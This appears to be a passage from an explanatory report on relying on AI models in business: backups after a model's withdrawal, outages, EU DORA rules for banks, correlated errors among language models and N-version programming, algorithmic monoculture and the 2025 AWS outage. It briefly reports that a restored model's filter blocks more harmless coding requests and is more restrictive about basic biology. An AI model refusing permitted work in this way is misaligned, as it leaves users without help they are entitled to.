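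After two years, the earlier setup might not work. The models GitHub removed in October included Claude Opus 4.7, which had been an obvious fallback in June. If nobody reviews a fallback, it can disappear while the main model is running normally.

Fable 5 also came back slightly different. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that some users found the restored model worse at coding and more restrictive about basic biology. A customer that switched back on 1 July without retesting could have been using a different mix of models than before.

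### Which backup survives which failure

Opus 4.8 was the easiest replacement, but some requests to it also failed during the suspension. On 16 June, about 10% of requests to all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Later that night, US time, Opus 4.8 had raised error rates for another 42 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

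Short failures were common, and the customers who had moved over from Fable 5 may not have caused this one. IsDown (2026) lists two similar incidents with Opus 4.8 on 29 May, before Fable 5 was released.

Even a 10% error rate can stop an agent. If a job takes 50 requests and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the agent will finish without an error only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). If it can try each request up to three times, the chance of finishing rises to about 95%. Retrying helps less when failures come in bursts, so the agent should wait longer after each failed attempt.

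On 3 September several generations of Claude, including versions of Fable, Mythos and Opus, failed at the same time, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939*. A customer using Fable as its main model and Opus as its backup would have had trouble with both.

| Backup | One model withdrawn | All of one supplier's models fail | The US blocks foreign access to all top American models |
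|---|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same supplier | Works | Fails | May work |
| The same model through another cloud | Fails | May work | Fails |
| A model from another American supplier | Works | Works | May fail |
| A model on the company's own computers | Works | Works | Works |
| Staff | Work, more slowly | Work, more slowly | Work, more slowly |

The last column is hypothetical, but foreign banks are taking the possibility seriously. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that the June restrictions pushed them to use more suppliers because they fear another abrupt loss of access. Concerns about cost also contributed to the change.

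A locally run model gives the most independence, since nobody can withdraw a copy the company already has. But someone has to maintain it, and the company needs enough computing power to run it. The company could store the model and rent computers only in an emergency, though other companies may want the same computers at the same time. A second supplier might also reject a sudden tenfold increase in requests from a customer that has barely used it, so the company should agree on a higher limit with it beforehand.

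### Getting a replacement ready

Replacing a model usually takes more than changing its name in the software. *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos vs Opus*, a developer's guide, warns that swapping only the name can break working software because Fable 5 and the Opus models accept different settings. Moving to another supplier usually changes more, including how the model calls tools and reports errors.

The replacement also has to be good enough at the job. *Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 Migration Guide 2026*, another developer's guide, recommends moving the hardest tasks to Fable 5 and leaving routine work on Opus 4.8, which costs roughly half as much. This is sensible while both models are available, but it gives Fable 5 the tasks that Opus 4.8 is most likely to struggle with as a fallback.

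The same guide suggests running a company's existing tests on both models and comparing how often each finishes the job and what it costs. It advises against rewriting the instructions and tools at the same time, because a developer couldn't tell which change caused a problem. These are individual developers' opinions, but the advice is standard engineering practice and also applies to a move in the other direction.

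Tests should measure how much work a model creates for people. Suppose the wholesaler tells its agent to refer any unusual invoice to a clerk. The main model refers 2% of them, or 8 out of 400, while the replacement applies "unusual" more broadly and refers 15%, or 60. Both may pay every normal invoice correctly, but the replacement takes up several more hours of a clerk's time. A clearer instruction, such as "refer any invoice more than 10% above the order", would make the two models behave more alike.

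If no model is available, the clerks have to pay the invoices themselves. At six minutes each, a day's 400 invoices take 40 hours. Two clerks working seven and a half hours each can pay 150, so the backlog would grow by 250 a day. They need a rule for which to pay first, perhaps those due that day and those from small suppliers. They also need logins, payment limits high enough for the job and regular practice, since manual skill fades without use, much as it does for pilots who rarely fly by hand.

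### Paying for a backup that may never run

Suppose the wholesaler spends £1,000 a month testing a second supplier's model, £300 on manual practice for the clerks, and £200 on sending a little live work to the second model. That comes to £18,000 a year. If a model were suddenly withdrawn, these preparations would shorten the stoppage by four and a half days, from five days to half a day.

| Cost of each lost day | Saving per withdrawal | Withdrawals needed to cover the cost |
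|---|---|---|
| £500 | £2,250 | Eight a year |
| £4,000 | £18,000 | One a year |
| £40,000 | £180,000 | One every ten years |

A company in the first row should save its agent's progress, let the work wait and spend the £18,000 on something else. In the last row, the backup is worth having even if withdrawals are rare. The middle row is harder to judge because one episode can't establish how often withdrawals happen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the June order the first known US use of export controls of its kind.

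This probably understates the benefit, because the same backup also covers ordinary outages. Part of the cost is unavoidable, since models get retired anyway, as when GitHub's customers had to move off four in October. A company that must retest its agent for every retirement can test a second supplier's model at the same time for a modest extra cost. The planned moves also let it practise switching when there is no emergency.

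*The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, concludes that nothing critical should depend on a single tool or model. This is good advice for critical work, but a company that applied it to every agent would spend a lot of money on backups for low-stakes work such as marketing drafts.

### What EU law requires of banks

Banks and other financial firms in the EU can't decide this purely on cost, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers their dependence on technology suppliers. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company providing information and communication technology, including software and data analysis, counts as a supplier. A company that sells a bank online access to an AI model would normally qualify.

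DORA's strictest supplier rules apply when a service supports a "critical or important" function, such as processing payments. Article 28 requires the firm to have an exit strategy that covers the supplier's failure, a decline in its quality and the end of the contract. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its own business. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, and test the plan sufficiently.

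Article 29 requires the firm to assess concentration risk before signing a contract for such a function. The firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on the same supplier, or closely connected ones, for other important services, then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. DORA doesn't ban dependence on one supplier or require a second model on standby, so a bank can accept the risk if it can justify doing so.

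A bank's separate suppliers may all build on Claude, much as the shop's two refund agents could share one model. DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and important subcontractors, so a bank that keeps its register well should be able to see the shared dependence.

Article 30 requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves away. In June, however, Anthropic couldn't lawfully have kept serving a German bank's foreign staff for another three months, even if the contract required it. An exit plan that relied on a transition period would have failed on the first evening, so a bank also needs a plan for losing the service immediately.

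### How supervisors apply DORA to AI

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, published *Orientierungshilfe KI* (2025) in December 2025. The guidance covers the development, testing, operation and decommissioning of AI systems, and includes a case study of an assistant built on a language model. It isn't binding, but Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) summarises its message as "firms must include AI fully in their existing technology governance, testing and supplier controls". A bank therefore can't treat an AI model as an experiment that falls outside DORA.

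EU authorities also directly supervise the most important suppliers, which they identify from the firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on it. All three cloud companies lost Fable 5 in June, so supervising them didn't protect their customers from a decision to withdraw the model. Banks must still manage their own dependence on supervised suppliers, as PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* explains.

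Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, and other authorities were already asking banks what they would do if a cloud provider or data centre became unavailable at short notice. The same question applies to losing access to an AI model.

The ECB's summer letters were mostly about AI-assisted cyberattacks. In a letter of 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the ECB (2026) cited DORA's requirement that banks oversee their supply chains. In July it told banks to submit action plans by 31 October, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. The plans had to address reliance on other companies' software, but the short-term priority was fixing security weaknesses. Neither letter limited how long a bank could take to replace an AI model.

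A bank can set that time for itself and test it. It could revoke an agent's access to its model late one Friday, without warning the team that runs the agent, and measure how long the team takes to restore the service. It should start with an agent whose work can safely wait until Monday.

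## Whether a second AI system is a real backup

A second supplier's model can keep a bank's agent running if the first supplier withdraws its model. It protects less well against wrong answers, because models from different companies may make the same mistake. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs for the same job, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works well only if the programs fail on different inputs.

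### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the best-known test of this, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar signals and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

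Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of those tests.

Chance alone would produce some joint failures. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

where p₁ is the first program's failure rate, and so on. If P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails, the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 126 joint failures in a million tests, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual number was ten times as high, or 100 standard deviations above the prediction. One pair of programs, from different universities, failed 2,297 and 936 times. Chance predicts that they would fail together about twice, but they did so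 325 times.

The students had found the same parts of the job difficult. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding can make the answer wrong in borderline cases. More than one overlooked a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' mathematics, not the specification. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

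Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the programming in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem small. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because a vote compares outputs and quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that the UCLA group hadn't reported a test of independence, whereas a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had done such a test and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

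Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, but they claimed only that the versions of their own program didn't fail independently. They didn't conclude that voting is useless. Groups of three versions gave a wrong majority about 0.004% of the time, far less than the 0.07% average failure rate of a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.0001%.

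### What a small overlap costs

Suppose each of two systems fails with probability p, and a share b of those failures is common to both. The probability that both fail is then about

bp + ((1 − b)p)².

The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The table shows the result when each system gets 1% of cases wrong.

| Share of failures in common | Both fail | Cases in 100,000 | Compared with independence |
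|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 10 | Same |
| 1% | 0.020% | 20 | 2 times |
| 10% | 0.108% | 108 | 11 times |
| 50% | 0.503% | 503 | 50 times |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 100 times |

With a 10% overlap, the second system still prevents nearly 90% of the failures. But a company that assumed independence would expect 10 double failures and get 108. Adding a third system with the same shared failures would reduce that only to about 100. Making both systems ten times as reliable would cut double failures about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the systems were independent.

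The difficulty is measuring b. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence for life-critical software. Critical systems on airliners are allowed to fail at most about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. A refund agent is much easier to check. If two agents each get 1% of cases wrong, a trial on 10,000 cases with known answers should produce about one double failure if they are independent and about 11 if the overlap is 10%.

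Which errors the company should count depends on how it uses the second system. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often two models are both wrong from how often they then give the same wrong answer. A standby that takes over is no use when it is also wrong, even if its answer is different. When two systems check each other, different wrong answers still reveal a problem. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. In Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways switched signals to red if its two programs disagreed. If there is a safe state to fall back on, such a check misses only identical mistakes.

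### How often AI models make the same mistake

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, because two good models agree most of the time simply by being right.

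When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, the only one of the two where Kim and colleagues could check this.

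More accurate models also had more similar errors. By the study's estimates, two HELM models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. Two strong models would also make fewer errors, so they may still be a better pair than two weak ones. But a company that buys the two best models gets less variety than it might expect from two different brands. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

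This also weakens AI checkers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, less accurate models scored too high because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the grading model's own. Claudius's AI chief executive likewise accepted Claudius's mistake about the onion contract.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, with which it shares an author. Jo, Garg and Raghavan point out that two students can both fail the hardest question in an exam without copying. They estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then measured how much the models agreed beyond what these estimates predicted. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some of it turned slightly negative.

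But the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues examined only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost uncorrelated. A correlation emerged as the researchers added other companies' models. They leave open whether the models in HELM share errors that question difficulty can't explain. They conclude that the more varied Hugging Face models do, and the pattern of shared errors appears to follow who developed the models.

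This dispute matters less to a company choosing a backup than to a researcher. If both models approve a wrong refund, the company loses the money whether they learned the same mistake or the case was hard. The cause does affect the remedy, since a model from a different developer may avoid a learned mistake but will probably struggle with a hard case too.

### More votes, few more opinions

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tests what happens when people combine several models, repeating the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Forty-eight programs passed the initial tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, against a prediction of 115. Geometry was again the problem. Many faulty programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest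 circle containing them.

Ron and colleagues are nevertheless enthusiastic about voting, because it cut the average from 387 failures per program to 131 per group of three. About 68% of the possible groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each on average, and a majority vote fails only when at least two of the three programs fail. One bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures by individual programs. Voting was therefore very effective against one unusually bad program but did little about the mistake that many programs shared.

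*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains in a broader test with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs.

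A simple formula shows why extra voters add so little. If the errors of any two voters have correlation r, then n voters are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.39 = 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence predicts less than one. Asking one model repeatedly is worse still. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from the same model, so no number of repeats would be worth even two independent votes.

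A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

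Multiple-choice tests may overstate the benefit of combining models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 frontier models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong. It did find open-ended mathematics and code problems that all of them got wrong, and no method of voting or choosing among the models can correct those failures. Estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models understated how often all the models failed together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, so it is safer to count these joint failures directly.

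### When every firm uses the best algorithm

The same problem can arise across separate firms in a market when each sensibly picks the most accurate algorithm on sale. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that the firms can then make worse decisions overall, even without unusual events or a breakdown in the algorithm.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own interviewers, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

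An invented example shows how the better algorithm can do harm. There are two strong candidates and one weak one, and every ranking puts the two strong candidates in random order. The interviewers rank the weak candidate first 10% of the time, second 50% and last 40%. The algorithm never ranks the weak candidate first, but ranks them second 44% of the time and last 56%.

| Rankings used | Chance that a firm hires a strong candidate |
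|---|---|
| Both use their own interviewers | 79.25% each |
| One uses the algorithm | 90.1% for that firm, 77.5% for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | 78% each |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and end up slightly worse off than when neither had it. The firm that chooses first always gets a strong candidate from the algorithm's list, but the second firm must take the next candidate on the same list, who is weak 44% of the time. If the second firm used its own interviewers, their first choice would often still be available, and a ranking's first choice is more reliable than its second.

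Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. First, when two rankings disagree about who comes first, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm choosing second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The algorithm must also be only somewhat more accurate than the interviewers, because a nearly perfect one would give both firms strong candidates.

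The loss in the example is small, and critics doubt that such losses are ever large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the harm in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare isn't grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a single shared system could combine many separate assessments. In its simulations, such a system did slightly better than firms choosing independently, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. The result depends on the assessments being independent, which is hard to arrange if they all come from language models.

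Kim and colleagues tried a similar market with real CVs and 20 language models. Firms made the worst hires when all of them used one model. They made the best hires when each used a recent model from a different company, even though these models were more alike than models chosen at random, so accuracy mattered more than variety. With 20 firms each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of candidates, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked candidates at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview (0.75²⁰), though some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable. Applicants who did get a job were more likely to get one they wanted when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

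### Copies that interfere with each other

Spare copies can also cause a failure. Starting late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault at AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted services for about fourteen and a half hours. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). The software at fault was conventional automation, not AI, and ran as three copies to survive the loss of a data centre.

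AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains what went wrong. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. One AWS program regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to list, and three identical programs called Enactors, each in a separate zone, put the plans into effect. That night, two of the Enactors got in each other's way:

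1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB.

None of the three Enactors could repair the result, and engineers restored the addresses by hand more than two and a half hours later. A single Enactor couldn't have collided with another, but it would have been a single point of failure. Repeating the check just before writing, or refusing to delete a plan in use, would have guarded against the collision while keeping the benefit of three Enactors.

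Other safeguards then made matters worse. Network delays caused healthy equipment to fail its health checks, so an automatic backup process took working capacity out of service until engineers turned it off. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as designed, but a system it relied on began returning invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate customers. AWS had prepared the site for that system to stop responding, but hadn't prepared it for invalid responses.

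This is the company's own account, but it is detailed and unflattering. AWS turned off the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity the backup process can remove. Two AI agents that can both change the same records need similar protection, even if each works perfectly alone.

### What makes a backup different

A backup that uses different data can catch errors in the first system's information. If two AI models see only the same loan application, neither can detect a false salary on it, however different the models are, but a much simpler program can by comparing the figure with payroll records. Shared instructions create the same problem. All 27 programs in the 1986 experiment were written from one specification, so any error in it could have reached every program.

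A backup that uses a different method helps when the first system has the right information but reasons wrongly from it. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, mixing models reduced shared failures more than changing the programming language or the prompt did. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) recommends choosing models partly for how much each adds to the others, which may mean choosing a weaker but less similar model over the second-best one. A conventional statistical model or a plain calculation differs from a language model even more than another language model does.

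A simple rule can catch more errors than a second AI. Suppose an AI gets 1% of payments wrong. Adding a second AI that is equally accurate but shares half the first one's errors would leave about 0.5% wrong, if the two always make the shared errors identically. A rule that rejects any payment more than 10% above the order amount might catch 60% of the first AI's errors, leaving 0.4%. If the rule catches the same proportion of the shared errors, using all three leaves 0.2%. The rule will also reject some correct payments, so someone has to check the payments it rejects.

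People can also provide a backup that differs from the first AI system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three AI models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between two human forecasters. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and the comparison doesn't show how closely people's errors match an AI's. But human and AI reviewers of research papers tended to notice different things. People aren't fully independent either, as the 27 students showed.

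A person adds much less after seeing the AI's answer, as with the radiologists who were misled by wrong suggestions. To get an independent opinion, a company has to ask for the person's answer first, which takes about as long as doing the job without AI. It can do this for a sample of cases. If a clerk decides 50 refunds a day before seeing the AI agent's decisions, and a manager settles the disagreements, the shop will have 10,000 independent decisions after 200 working days.
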